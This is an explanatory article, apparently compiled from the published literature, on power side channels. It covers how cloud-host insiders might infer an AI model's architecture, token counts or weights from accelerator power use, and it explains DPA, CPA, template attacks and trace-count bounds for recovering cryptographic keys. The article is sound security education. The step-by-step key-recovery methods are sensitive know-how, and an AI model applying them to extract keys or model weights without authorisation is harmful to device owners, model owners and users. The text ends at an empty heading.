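# Power Side Channels and the Cloud Host: What an Insider Could Learn About an AI System from Its Electricity Use

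## What a power side channel is, and who the insider at the host is

A power side channel is an unintended leak of information about a computation through the electricity it uses. A chip's power draw rises and falls with the work it does, so a record of the draw reveals something about the work. Since 1998 researchers have used this effect to recover secret keys from encryption hardware. It now matters for AI as well, because the companies that build large language models often run them on machines they do not own. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. This raises the question of whether an insider at the host could learn what a model is doing from its electricity use.

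### Why the current depends on the work

A digital chip consists of transistors, which act as switches, wired together into logic gates. Each time a transistor switches, charge moves, which consumes power and gives off electromagnetic radiation. The chip's total power draw at any moment is the sum of a very large number of these small events. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons why the sum varies. First, it depends on the operation, since a processor may use a different circuit to add two numbers than to load one from a register (a small store inside the processor). Second, it depends on the data, since more transistors may switch when the processor adds the bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00.

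For CMOS circuits, the kind in nearly all modern chips, Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, writes the switching part of the power as

P(dynamic) = C × V² × P(0→1) × f

where C is the load capacitance (how much charge a gate must take on, per volt, to change its output), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and P(0→1) is the probability that the output goes from 0 to 1 in a given clock cycle. The chip's design fixes C, and its settings fix V and f. That leaves P(0→1), which depends on the program and on the numbers the program handles. Chips also draw a steady current that seeps through transistors when nothing switches. Engineers call it "leakage current", an unlucky name, because in the side-channel literature *leakage* means the part of a measurement that depends on the operation performed or the data processed.

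The data being processed can account for a large share of a modern AI chip's power draw. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) repeatedly multiplied 16,384 by 16,384 matrices on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. The chip drew about 239 watts when every element of a matrix was the same number. With random elements it drew about 398 watts, 67% more, and ran about 4% slower. When half of each matrix was zeros, finely interleaved with random numbers, the chip drew as much as it had with fully random matrices. The draw fell sharply when one repeated number replaced the random ones, in a pattern of whole rows and columns. They concluded that the energy used by the arithmetic units depends less on the values themselves than on how much the values change from one row or column to the next. On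 an AMD server processor the gap between fixed and random matrices was smaller, about 19%.

A matrix of one repeated number is an extreme case, and double-precision arithmetic uses 64 bits per number, while language models commonly use 16 or fewer. Gregersen and colleagues (2024) varied the distribution of the values, the similarity of their bits and the share of zeros, and found power changes approaching 40%, according to a summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). In their main experiments the running time stayed the same to the microsecond, so timing alone would not have distinguished the inputs. Neither group tried to recover a number from a matrix, and an average over a whole run would be poorly suited to that. Both showed that total power varies with the data, which any power analysis depends on.

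### Traces and leakage models

A *power trace* is a series of power or current readings from a device while it computes. To infer a value from a trace, an analyst needs a *leakage model*, a rule that predicts how much power the device will draw when it processes a given value. The two simplest models are based on bit counts. The *Hamming weight* of a value is the number of 1s in its binary form, and the *Hamming distance* between two values is the number of bit positions in which they differ.

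In binary, the bytes A7 and B9 are 10100111 and 10111001. Each contains five 1s, so both have a Hamming weight of 5, and a model based on Hamming weight predicts the same power for either. They differ in four positions, so the Hamming distance between them is 4. A model based on Hamming distance predicts power use from four bit-flips when B9 overwrites A7 in a register, and from none when A7 overwrites another copy of A7. This fits the A100 result, where a long run of identical numbers used little power because few bits flipped.

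Both rules are simplifications. Standaert notes that they treat a change from 0 to 1 like a change from 1 to 0 and count every bit equally. In a real circuit, the current peaks highest when a gate charges, on the change from 0 to 1, and some parts of a chip affect power use more than others. Analysts therefore often build better models from measurements of the device itself. But the simple rules still work fairly well, including on graphics chips. *Hot Pixels* (2023) describes a test in which GPUs shifted the bits of integers back and forth, so that the experimenters knew how many bits flipped each time. On a GPU that held its clock steady at 1.92 GHz, the Hamming distance had a correlation of 0.964 with power and 0.914 with temperature, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. These conditions were close to ideal, since the chip repeated one contrived operation while the experimenters averaged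 over 20 seconds.

The electromagnetic field around a chip comes from the same currents. By the Biot–Savart law, the magnetic field is proportional to the current, so it also varies with the data. Standaert notes that the field also depends on the current's direction, which a power measurement does not capture. The statistics are much the same for both, and researchers read the two literatures together. Several published attacks on AI hardware, including the one in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), measure the field instead of the supply current.

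### How an accelerator runs a language model

An *accelerator* is a chip built to do many multiplications in parallel. NVIDIA's A100, for example, has 3,456 units for double-precision arithmetic alone, each able to do one multiply-and-add per clock cycle. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on accelerators from NVIDIA (GPUs), Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium).

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, which are numbers fixed by training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025). When a service starts, the server copies the weights from its main memory into the accelerators' memory, where they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs. One deployment may answer millions of requests with the same weights (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026).

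When a prompt arrives, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The accelerator multiplies these lists by the weights of the model's first layer, applies some simple functions to the results, and passes them to the next layer. This repeats through every layer, and there are often dozens. The temporary numbers produced along the way are called *activations*. The final output is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software uses the scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

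A GPU's power draw changes as it runs this loop. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of GPU power readings, describes two phases. In *prefill*, the GPU processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which takes a short time and a lot of power. In *decode*, it produces the reply one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching weights and stored results from memory, so this phase lasts longer and draws less power. Training has a different cycle, with a forward pass, a longer backward pass that works out how to change the weights, and an update. Occasionally the computation largely pauses while the system saves a copy of the model, and power drops to near the level of an idle GPU.

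A busy server usually groups requests into a *batch* and processes them together because this is more economical. Wang and colleagues found that going from 1 to 256 simultaneous requests cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72. A large model also does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split it across many, which pass activations to each other over fast links within a rack and networks between racks. So the work on one user's prompt spreads over many chips, each of which is also working on other users' prompts.

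### What there is to learn

"What the model is doing" can mean several things, and they are not equally hard to observe. From coarse to fine:

1. The kind of work: whether a chip is training a model, serving one, or running something unrelated.
2. The architecture: how many layers the model has, how large they are and in what order the operations run.
3. Token counts: the length of the prompts and the replies.
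4. Inputs and outputs: the text itself.
5. Activations: the temporary numbers inside the model while it handles one input.
6. Weights: the numbers that define the model, and with which a thief could run a copy.

An observer would infer the kind of work, the architecture and the token counts mainly from which operations a chip runs and for how long. Two prompts of equal length involve much the same operations, as do two models with the same architecture but different weights. To tell such prompts or models apart, the observer has to rely on how power use varies with the data, and that variation is mixed with the power drawn by everything else the chip is doing at that moment.

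Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model's owner, who wants to keep the architecture and weights confidential, from the user, who wants the same for inputs and outputs. Activations have little value in themselves, but an attacker can use them to recover the text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* cites earlier work that reconstructed prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, which its last layer outputs. According to the same paper, most side-channel research on machine learning has targeted the architecture, the weights or the users' inputs.

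### Who is at the host

The *host* is the company that owns and runs the machines, and the *tenant* is the customer whose work runs on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two common arrangements. The cloud company may rent out machines and accelerators on which an AI model's owner builds its own service, or it may offer the model through its own interface. Amazon does the latter with Bedrock, where more than 100,000 customers run Claude, by Anthropic's count. In both arrangements, the hardware sits in the host's building and the host's staff control it.

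A *co-tenant* is another customer whose work runs on the same equipment. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) treats co-tenants and rogue administrators as separate threats. The difference matters for power side channels because an administrator with full privileges can inspect a machine's memory unless something prevents it, while a co-tenant has no privileges at the host and must work through whatever the two customers share.

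A *malicious insider* is a person with legitimate access at the host who uses it against the tenant. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* distinguishes malicious insiders from negligent ones, who expose systems by accident, and manipulated ones, whom an outsider tricks into handing over credentials. Negligence probably causes more trouble for cloud services overall, but power analysis takes intent. An outsider with a stolen login could also read whatever sensors the employee could read.

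"Insider" covers many jobs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the people with privileged access as those who handle the host machine, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several tenants), storage, the network, the data centre and support. A cloud administrator may never enter the building, while an electrician may work there every day without a login. What either could learn from power use depends on where they can measure it.

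### Three places to measure

Accelerators contain sensors that report power, temperature and load to software. These readings are called *telemetry*. On the supercomputer that Bhalachandra and colleagues used, NVIDIA's tools could deliver a power reading every millisecond, but the team took one every 100 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues nominally used the same interval. A GPU running at 1.92 GHz goes through about 190 million clock cycles in that time, so the telemetry is coarse. However, a person with the right login can collect it remotely from a great many chips.

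Meters on racks and buildings measure the total power drawn by everything behind them, including fans and network switches as well as accelerators. Any single chip's contribution mostly disappears into that total, except when chips act in step. Wang and colleagues describe clusters in which thousands of accelerators shift together between computing, communicating and idling, so their power swings add up and become large enough to worry grid operators.

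A probe at the board or chip measures the current or the electromagnetic field directly, which requires physical access to the particular machine. The cryptographic literature relies largely on such measurements. One smart-card trace in the paper by Kocher and colleagues was sampled at 100 million readings per second, ten million times the rate of a sensor that software reads every 100 milliseconds. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes what the AI developer's protected service guards against, includes a privileged insider at the cloud provider among the threats it covers. It classes power and electromagnetic analysis as attacks that need deep physical access, and lists them as a risk that has not been fully eliminated. NVIDIA's document similarly excludes side channels and physical attacks from the protection offered by *confidential computing*, hardware that encrypts and isolates a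 tenant's data in use so that the host's software cannot read it.

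## How power analysis recovers a cryptographic key

### The announcement in 1998

Kocher (1998) made the methods public in *Differential Power Analysis*, a message to the cypherpunks privacy mailing list. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun had developed them at Cryptography Research, a consulting firm in San Francisco. The three had tested the methods on a large number of smart cards, the plastic cards whose chip guards a secret key for a phone network or an electronic-cash scheme. Every card was vulnerable, and Kocher wrote that they did not believe any card on the market was immune.

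According to Cryptography Research's *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis and Related Attacks*, the company had already spent a year and a half working on the problem with smart card vendors. SecureIDNews' *A new license fee for every smart card?* (2005) reported that the industry publicly played down the threat, saying that the attacks had happened only in laboratories and nobody had compromised a card in use. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, was more worried. Peterson's *Power Cracking of Cash Card Codes* (1998) reported that he thought attackers on a low budget could now extract keys that had previously required a moderately well-equipped lab. Kocher pointed out that a card in a wallet was safe, because the attacker needs equipment attached to the card or very close to it.

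Kocher, Jaffe and Jun reported in *Differential Power Analysis*, a 1999 conference paper with the same title as the announcement, that they had extracted keys from almost 50 products. By late 2004 the company's head of licensing was saying that virtually every chip card on the market used its patented countermeasures, though the company was then about to charge for them.

### Reading the key from one trace

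*Simple power analysis* (SPA) means reading the sequence of operations directly from one or a few power traces. It recovers a key when the operations the chip performs depend on the key.

RSA, a widely used public-key system, is the standard example. To decrypt a message, the chip raises a number m to a secret exponent. One common procedure works through the exponent's binary digits from left to right. At every digit the chip squares its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies the result by m. If the exponent is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the chip starts from 1, squares and multiplies to get m, squares and multiplies to get m³, only squares to get m⁶, then squares and multiplies to get m¹³.

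In a trace that Kocher and colleagues published in their 2011 introduction to the subject, multiplications drew more power than squarings and appeared as taller bumps. A short bump followed by a tall one meant a 1, and a short bump with no tall one after it meant a 0, so the researchers could read the secret exponent off the trace digit by digit.

An attacker can sometimes recover a key from only part of a secret number. Another device in the same paper used a fresh random number for each digital signature, as elliptic-curve signatures require. Comparing pairs of traces revealed 20 of that number's roughly 168 bits for each signature. That was enough for a lattice attack, a known algebraic technique, to recover the signing key.

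The obvious defense against SPA is to write code that goes through the same steps for every key. Kocher remarked in 1998 that building SPA-resistant devices was not particularly difficult. SPA also requires variation large enough to see in a single trace, which most encryption hardware does not produce. The chip performs the same operations for every key and only the numbers differ, and the effect of one number on the power draw is usually smaller than the noise.

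### Sorting many traces by a guess

*Differential power analysis* (DPA) averages many power traces to reduce noise. The attacker guesses a small part of the key, uses the guess to sort the traces into two groups, and checks whether the group averages differ.

The usual example is AES, the cipher that replaced DES as the US government standard. Its 128-bit version encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a 16-byte key. Someone trying every key would face 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

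NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* specifies the opening steps. First the chip combines each byte of the plaintext (the data to encrypt) with the matching byte of the key by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. Then it replaces each resulting byte with another from a fixed public table, called the S-box. If X is a plaintext byte, K the key byte and S the table, the chip computes

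I = S[X ⊕ K]

The attacker knows X and S. K is secret, but it is the same in every encryption and can take only 256 values. So for each possible K, the attacker can work out what I would have been in every encryption on record. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Record a power trace for each of many encryptions with different plaintexts, and note the plaintexts.
2. Guess a value for one key byte.
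3. For each trace, compute I from the plaintext byte and the guess, and look at a single bit of it, such as the last one.
4. Put the traces where that bit should be 1 in one group and those where it should be 0 in the other.
5. Average each group at every moment in time and subtract one average from the other.
6. Repeat for all 256 guesses and look for the one whose difference shows clear spikes.

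In symbols, if T_i[j] is the reading at moment j in trace i, the result for a guess is

Δ[j] = (average of T_i[j] where the predicted bit is 1) − (average of T_i[j] where it is 0)

With the right guess, the two groups differ in a bit that the chip computed, so their average power differs at the moments when the chip handles that bit. Other bits, unrelated activity and measurement error are spread evenly over both groups, and their effect on the difference shrinks as the number of traces grows. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so each group contains about the same mixture of real 1s and 0s and the difference tends to zero.

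As an example with a few S-box values, suppose the true key byte is 103 (67 in hexadecimal) and the wrong guess is 104 (68 in hexadecimal).

| Plaintext byte | S-box output if K = 103 | Last bit | S-box output if K = 104 | Last bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 85 | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| A7 | BA | 0 | 8A | 0 |
| B6 | 3E | 0 | 1D | 1 |
| B9 | 1D | 1 | 3E | 0 |

The wrong guess puts the traces for 00 and A7 in the correct groups and swaps those for B6 and B9. Over thousands of random plaintexts, it sorts about half the traces correctly, which is no better than chance.

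### 4,000 traces from a smart card

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a smart card in 2011. They recorded 4,000 traces of AES encryptions, each with a random plaintext and all with the same key. They knew the key, so they could compute the true S-box outputs and see how much the power consumption depended on them.

When the card computed the first S-box output, the power readings averaged 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 10.66. The mean was 116.9 (standard deviation 10.7) when the last bit of the output was 1, and 121.9 (standard deviation 9.7) when it was 0. On this card, a 1 drew less power than a 0. The direction of the difference depends on details of the circuit and doesn't affect the method.

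A gap of 5 units between two distributions about 10 units wide is small. Someone who saw one reading and guessed the bit from whether it fell above or below the midpoint would be right about 60% of the time. Averages are much more precise. With 4,000 traces there are about 2,000 in each group, and the standard error of the difference between the group means is

√(10.7²/2,000 + 9.7²/2,000) ≈ 0.32

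The gap of 5 is then about 15 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With 100 traces, about 50 per group, the standard error is about 2.04 and the gap is only about 2.4 standard errors.

A gap of 2.4 standard errors would be respectable evidence in a single comparison, but the attacker makes 256. If the wrong guesses produced only random fluctuations, about four of the 255 would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, by chance. The attacker also usually doesn't know when the leakage occurs and has to search many moments in the trace, which makes large chance gaps even more likely.

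With all 4,000 traces, the difference for guess 103, the correct value, had large spikes. The neighbouring guesses that Kocher and colleagues plotted, 101, 102, 104 and 105, gave much smaller spikes or almost flat lines. The first spike for 103 came when the card computed the chosen bit. More followed as the card kept using that bit during the first round, but none appeared in the second round, by which time AES had mixed the bit with many others. The spikes were invisible in the averages and stood out only after one average was subtracted from the other and the difference was magnified 15 times.

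The attacker then repeats this for the other 15 key bytes, using the same 4,000 traces. The attacker can test each byte without knowing the others, so the numbers of guesses add rather than multiply. The total is 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests instead of 2^128.

Kocher and colleagues also attacked an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, while it encrypted one megabyte of data in 65,536 AES operations. The FPGA leaked less information per encryption than the smart card, but it performed many more encryptions per second, which made up for this. Encrypting the data and recovering the complete key took 125 seconds in total.

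### Using the whole value

Basic DPA uses one bit of the S-box output and treats the other seven as noise, which wastes information. In the smart card data, the last bit accounts for only about 5.5% of the variance in the readings, but Kocher and colleagues found that sorting by any of the other bits also separated the traces clearly. If all eight bits had independent effects of the same size, together they would account for roughly 44%.

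*Correlation power analysis* (CPA) uses them together. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, introduced the method in 2004, working at the smart card maker Gemplus. They assumed that the power W follows

W = a × H(D ⊕ R) + b

where D is the value that the chip is handling, R is the value that the same wires or register held just before, and H(D ⊕ R) is the Hamming distance between the two. The constant a converts bit-flips into power, and b stands for everything else, noise included.

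For each guess at the key, the attacker predicts the Hamming distance for every trace, then computes the correlation between those predictions and the measured power. The guess with the highest correlation is the best candidate. CPA predicts how many bits flip, from 0 to 8 for a one-byte value, instead of sorting traces into two groups, and it ranks all the guesses on a common scale.

Brier and colleagues tried it on an unprotected smart card chip running DES, which uses its key in 6-bit pieces, each with 64 possible values. With only 40 traces, the correct value ranked first for all eight pieces, with a correlation of 87% to 92%, compared with 67% to 77% for the best wrong guess. On a chip that handled 32 bits at a time, they used 100 traces. The correct value again ranked first for every piece, but for half of the pieces its correlation was only about 50%, which they attributed to an imperfect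 model of the chip's power use. They also knew exactly how the software stored its tables, which an outsider might not.

Ghost peaks were a second reason to want a better method than DPA. In practice, DPA on DES sometimes produced these spikes for wrong guesses, and they could be taller than the spike for the right guess. Collecting more traces did not help. On the chip studied, each stored byte held the outputs of two S-boxes, so the bits that DPA treated as random noise were correlated with the bit it was testing. Modelling the whole byte accounts for these correlations.

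The drawback of correlation power analysis (CPA) is that it depends on the leakage model. Kocher and colleagues found that models based on Hamming weight or Hamming distance worked reasonably well for software on some 8-bit microcontrollers, but less well on larger chips and processors. If CPA finds nothing, the attacker cannot tell whether the chip leaks little or the model is wrong. Brier and colleagues conceded that plain differential power analysis (DPA) remained useful for unusual hardware whose behaviour an attacker could not model.

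### Learning the leakage from a copy of the device

The attacks described so far need many traces recorded under the same key. *Template Attacks* (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, 2002) showed that one trace can be enough if the attacker has a second, identical device and can program it freely, including setting its key.

The attacker first runs the copy with each candidate value of some part of the key, typically recording about 1,000 traces per value. For each value, the attacker computes the average trace and a description of the noise around it, including how the noise at one moment relates to the noise at another. Together these form a *template*. The attacker then finds the template under which the single trace from the real target is most likely. This method measures the noise precisely, whereas DPA tries to average it away. It also doesn't need CPA's assumption that power follows a bit count,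 because the templates come from measurements. Researchers call this kind of attack *profiled* because the attacker builds a profile of the device before turning to the target.

Chari and colleagues tested RC4, a cipher that produces a stream of pseudorandom bytes. RC4 mixes the key into a 256-byte table once, at the start, and no outside data enters the table after that. A well-designed product does not let an attacker watch the same start-up repeatedly, so the attacker cannot collect the traces DPA needs. SPA also fails. When Chari and colleagues subtracted pairs of single traces, the two traces from the same key differed more than the two from different keys. Consistent differences between keys appeared only when they averaged several dozen traces.

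Templates could still distinguish the keys. Chari and colleagues picked ten values of the first key byte that were hard to tell apart, built templates from 2,000 traces of each, and classified tens of thousands of new traces one at a time. They identified the correct value 99.3% of the time on average and 98.1% in the worst case. When they ignored how noise at different moments was correlated, the error rate for similar keys was as high as 35%.

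An extrapolation to all 256 possible values put the success rate at about 95%. An attacker can do better by keeping a shortlist of every value whose likelihood is close enough to the best. By the same extrapolation, the shortlist would include the right value 98.7% of the time and contain 1.3 candidates on average. The attacker then extends each candidate with every possible second byte, compares a longer stretch of the trace with longer templates, and prunes again.

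Chari and colleagues called this the strongest possible side-channel attack in an information-theoretic sense because it uses all the information in the sample. They also identified its weakness, which is that the attacker needs an identical device they can program, and thought the number of templates made the work daunting. The templates fit less well if the target randomizes its computations and the attacker cannot control that randomness on the copy.

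### Why a key is such a good target

Power analysis can recover a cryptographic key mainly because the attacker knows the input, the input varies, the secret splits into small parts, the device uses the same secret over many traces, and the attacker can tell a wrong guess from the right one. Engineers have learned how much each of these conditions matters from cases where it is missing.

The attacker normally needs to know the plaintext, and it has to vary. If every encryption had the same plaintext byte, S[X ⊕ K] would also be the same every time, and each guess would put all the traces in one group, with nothing to compare. If the plaintext varied but the attacker did not know it, they could not predict the bit and sort the traces. The attacker can also use the ciphertext instead. On the FPGA, Kocher and colleagues used only the ciphertext and worked backwards to the key of the last round.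 Some attacks work even when the input is partly unknown. Some systems encrypt a counter that goes up by one each time, and an attacker who does not know its starting value can treat that value as part of the secret. In other cases, the attacker can estimate the input from one part of the trace and test the key on another.

An attacker can guess the key one byte at a time because each S-box output in the first round of AES depends on only one key byte. The next steps shift the bytes around and combine them in groups of four, so each resulting byte depends on four key bytes. Predicting one of these bytes in full would mean testing 2^32 combinations, about 4.3 billion, though attackers who can choose the plaintexts have cut this to 2^24 or 2^16. After another round, each byte depends on the entire key, and guessing piece by piece no longer works. Attacks therefore concentrate on the first and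 last rounds, where the attacker is only a step or two away from known data.

An attacker can average many traces because the device reuses its key. One trace carries very little information about any byte of the key, but NIST describes an AES key as typically set up in advance and kept for many uses of the cipher, so the 4,000 traces can all concern the same 16 bytes. To limit this reuse, Kocher and colleagues suggested in 1999 that devices count how often they use a key and stop at a set limit, and that they scramble the key between transactions so that partial knowledge of the old key is useless against the new one. Masking, which splits every secret value into fresh random shares, serves a similar purpose because the chip no longer handles the same secret-dependent value each time. A template attack can work without repeated traces from the target, but only because the attacker has already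 collected thousands from the copy.

The last condition concerns how much the predictions change when a guess is slightly wrong. Suppose AES had no S-box and the attacker had to test the last bit of X ⊕ K. Only the last bit of K affects that bit, so half of the 256 guesses would give the right predictions and the other half would give the opposite ones. The differences would all have the same size and vary only in sign, so the attacker would learn at most one bit of K. Using the whole byte would help only somewhat, because a guess with one wrong bit out of eight would still have three quarters of the correct guess's correlation, according to the formula that Brier and colleagues derived.

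The S-box helps the attacker tell the correct key guess from one that is nearly correct. Cipher designers made it non-linear to resist mathematical attacks, but this also means that a guess with a single wrong bit gives predictions that look almost unrelated to the correct ones. Some S-boxes separate guesses less well than others. In the fifth S-box of DES, Brier and colleagues found two key values that predict the same output bit for 56 of the 64 possible inputs, which helps explain the ghost peaks. Once the attacker has recovered every piece of the key, they can confirm it by encrypting a known plaintext and checking that the output matches.

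Ordinary arithmetic separates guesses less sharply than an S-box. Kocher and colleagues showed this with a device that began each RSA decryption by dividing the incoming number by a secret prime. They guessed the leading digits of the prime, predicted one bit of the quotient for each guess, and plotted the strength of the resulting signal. The prime began with C083 in hexadecimal, but the signal formed a broad peak from C074 to C092, because dividing by a slightly different number gives nearly the same quotient. The attack could still recover the whole prime by repeating the test over narrower and narrower ranges.

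## How much a power measurement can reveal

Kocher and colleagues used 4,000 traces against one smart card, while Brier and colleagues needed only 40 against another. Engineers call the number of traces an attack needs its *measurement to disclosure*, according to the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025). This number depends on how strongly the secret affects each reading and how strongly other factors do. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, gives a minimum number of traces that holds for every method of analysis.

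### The chip as a noisy channel

*Best Information is Most Successful* (de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, 2019) treats a power attack as a message passing through a noisy channel. The unintended message is the key byte K. The chip combines K with a known text byte T, and processing the result uses power Y = f(T ⊕ K). Other activity in the chip and imperfections in the measurement add noise N, so the attacker's reading is X = Y + N. The attacker then uses a statistical method to guess K from T and X.

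The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the variance in the readings that comes from the value of interest, divided by the variance from everything else:

SNR = Var(Y) / Var(N)

On the smart card that Kocher and colleagues measured, the last bit of the S-box output accounted for about 5.5% of the variance. The other 94.5% counts as noise, so the SNR for that bit was about 0.058.

*Mutual information* measures how much a reading reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the secret, in bits:

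I(K; X) = H(K) − H(K | X)

Here H(K) is the *entropy* of the key byte, or the uncertainty before the measurement, and H(K | X) is the average uncertainty remaining afterwards. A key byte that is equally likely to be any of 256 values has an entropy of 8 bits.

*Towards Security Limits in Side-Channel Attacks* (Standaert, Peeters and colleagues, 2006) considers an attacker who perfectly reads the Hamming weight of one S-box output. If the weight is 8, only one value fits and the attacker knows the key byte. If it is 4, 70 values fit. On average, the reading gives the attacker about 2.54 bits of information, and their best guess is right 9 times in 256, compared with once in 256 without the reading. Another encryption with a different plaintext gives a different list of candidates, and the true byte must be on both lists. In the paper's simulations, four perfect readings identified the byte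 about 85% of the time. Noise reduces what the attacker learns from each reading, and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 the success rate of a single reading falls back towards 1 in 256.

### Why weak leakage takes so many traces

In correlation power analysis (CPA), if the leakage model is exactly right, the correlation ρ for the correct guess follows from the SNR:

ρ² = SNR / (1 + SNR)

At an SNR of 0.01, ρ is about 0.1. But the attacker can only estimate ρ from n traces, with a random error of about 1/√n. With 100 traces the error is about 0.1, so a wrong guess with no real correlation can easily look as good as the right one. With 10,000 traces the error is about 0.01, and the right guess stands out.

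To keep the right guess the same number of standard errors above the wrong ones, √n must grow in proportion to 1/ρ, so the number of traces n grows in proportion to 1/ρ². Nagpal (2024), in *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, gives two working rules that follow from this. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed, and doubling the noise variance doubles it. A poor leakage model also increases the number needed. If its predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with the data-dependent part of the power, the measured correlation is half what a perfect model would give.

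Mangard, Oswald and Popp's textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* has a rule of thumb for small correlations:

n ≈ 28 / ρ²

The 28 comes from requiring the correct guess to have a higher correlation than a given wrong one with 99.99% confidence, which means a gap of 3.72 standard errors. Each estimated correlation has a variance of about 1/n, so the difference between two of them has a variance of about 2/n. Solving ρ = 3.72 × √(2/n) gives n ≈ 27.7/ρ². For the last bit on the smart card, where ρ² was 0.055, the rule gives about 510 traces. This fits the earlier finding that 100 traces were too few and 4,000 were more than enough.

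The derivation treats the two correlations as independent. *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) proposed a statistical method for estimating the number of traces needed. De Chérisey and colleagues call the method's result untrustworthy because it relies on the same assumption about wrong guesses. In a real cipher, the predictions for different guesses are related, as the ghost peaks in DES show.

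### A minimum for every method

The rule of thumb applies to one method, and a better one might need fewer traces. De Chérisey and colleagues therefore looked for the minimum number of traces that any method would need. Their argument has three steps.

1. An attacker who recovers the key byte must have received enough information to identify it. For certainty that is all 8 bits, and for a lower success rate it is less.
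2. Processing cannot add information. This is the *data processing inequality*, and it means that no calculation on the traces can tell the attacker more about the key than the traces already contain.
3. A set of q traces carries at most q times the information in one trace. It usually carries less, because the traces partly overlap in what they reveal.

Together these give, for a secret of n bits,

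n − (1 − P) log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − H₂(P) ≤ q × I

where P is the attacker's probability of success, I is the information per trace, and H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. The left side is zero when P = 1/2ⁿ, the success rate of a blind guess, and rises to n when P = 1. So an attacker who wants to be certain needs at least n/I traces.

If the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), one sample carries at most

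I ≤ ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

bits. At an SNR of 0.01 that is 0.0072 bits, so recovering an 8-bit key byte with certainty takes at least 8/0.0072, or about 1,100 traces. An attacker content with a 90% success rate still needs at least about 940. The rule of thumb gives about 2,800.

The gap between 1,100 and 2,800 traces arises partly because the minimum ignores the overlap between traces, which De Chérisey and colleagues note makes it inaccurate for real attacks. They simulated how the total information grows with the number of traces and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives a closer estimate that still depends only on the SNR. For the same key byte and a 99% success rate, that estimate is about 2,070 traces. Because it comes from a fit, it lacks the guarantee of the simpler bound.

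They compared the closer estimate with data from the first DPA Contest, a public competition in 2008 and 2009 in which entrants all attacked the same recordings of a chip running DES. For each of the eight 6-bit pieces of the first round key, they found the highest SNR in the trace and counted how many traces CPA needed to succeed 99% of the time. The last column below gives the rule of thumb's estimates for the same SNRs.

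| Key piece | SNR | Estimated minimum | Traces CPA needed | 28/ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.144 | 112 | 230 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 203 | 350 | 390 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 208 | 350 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 220 | 450 | 420 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 243 | 300 | 470 |
| 6 | 0.151 | 107 | 190 | 210 |
| 7 | 0.079 | 198 | 330 | 380 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 118 | 270 | 230 |

CPA needed between 1.2 and 2.3 times the estimated minimum. The rule of thumb was within about 16% of the actual number for every piece except the fifth, which it overestimated by more than 50%.

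These minimums assume one reading per trace. When de Chérisey and colleagues combined readings from the two best moments for the first key piece, the SNR rose from 0.144 to 0.228 and the estimated minimum fell from 112 traces to 73. The winner of the contest recovered the key with 45 traces on average, by combining three moments from the first round with three from the last. So a minimum calculated from one SNR applies only to that reading, and an attacker who finds more leaking moments in the trace can succeed with fewer traces.

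An attacker can also stop measuring early and search through the remaining candidates. With 40 traces at an SNR of 1/8, the attacker learns at most 3.4 of the 8 bits of a key byte. De Chérisey and colleagues calculate that finding the byte would then take at least about 9 tries on average. If the attacker can't check the 16 bytes of an AES key one at a time, finding the whole key would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ tries, still far fewer than trying every possible key.

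An attacker with many traces may therefore need only a little information from each. Kocher (2005), in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, warned that leaks of a thousandth of a bit or less per transaction can compromise a key when an attacker combines many transactions. For small devices such as smart cards, Kocher saw no reliable way to rule out leaks this small.

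Nobody can measure the mutual information of a real chip exactly, because that would require the true probability distribution of its leakage, which even the manufacturer does not know. CESCA Lab's *What is Perceived Information?* explains how researchers instead estimate a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is *perceived information*, which is what an attacker can extract with an estimated model of the chip. The upper bound is *hypothetical information*. In the tutorial, computing the upper bound for 10,000 traces took about 70 hours, and at a few moments the lower bound came out slightly above it, which the tutorial does not explain. The SNR, which is much quicker to compute, followed almost the same curve as the perceived information.

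### Noise from parallel work

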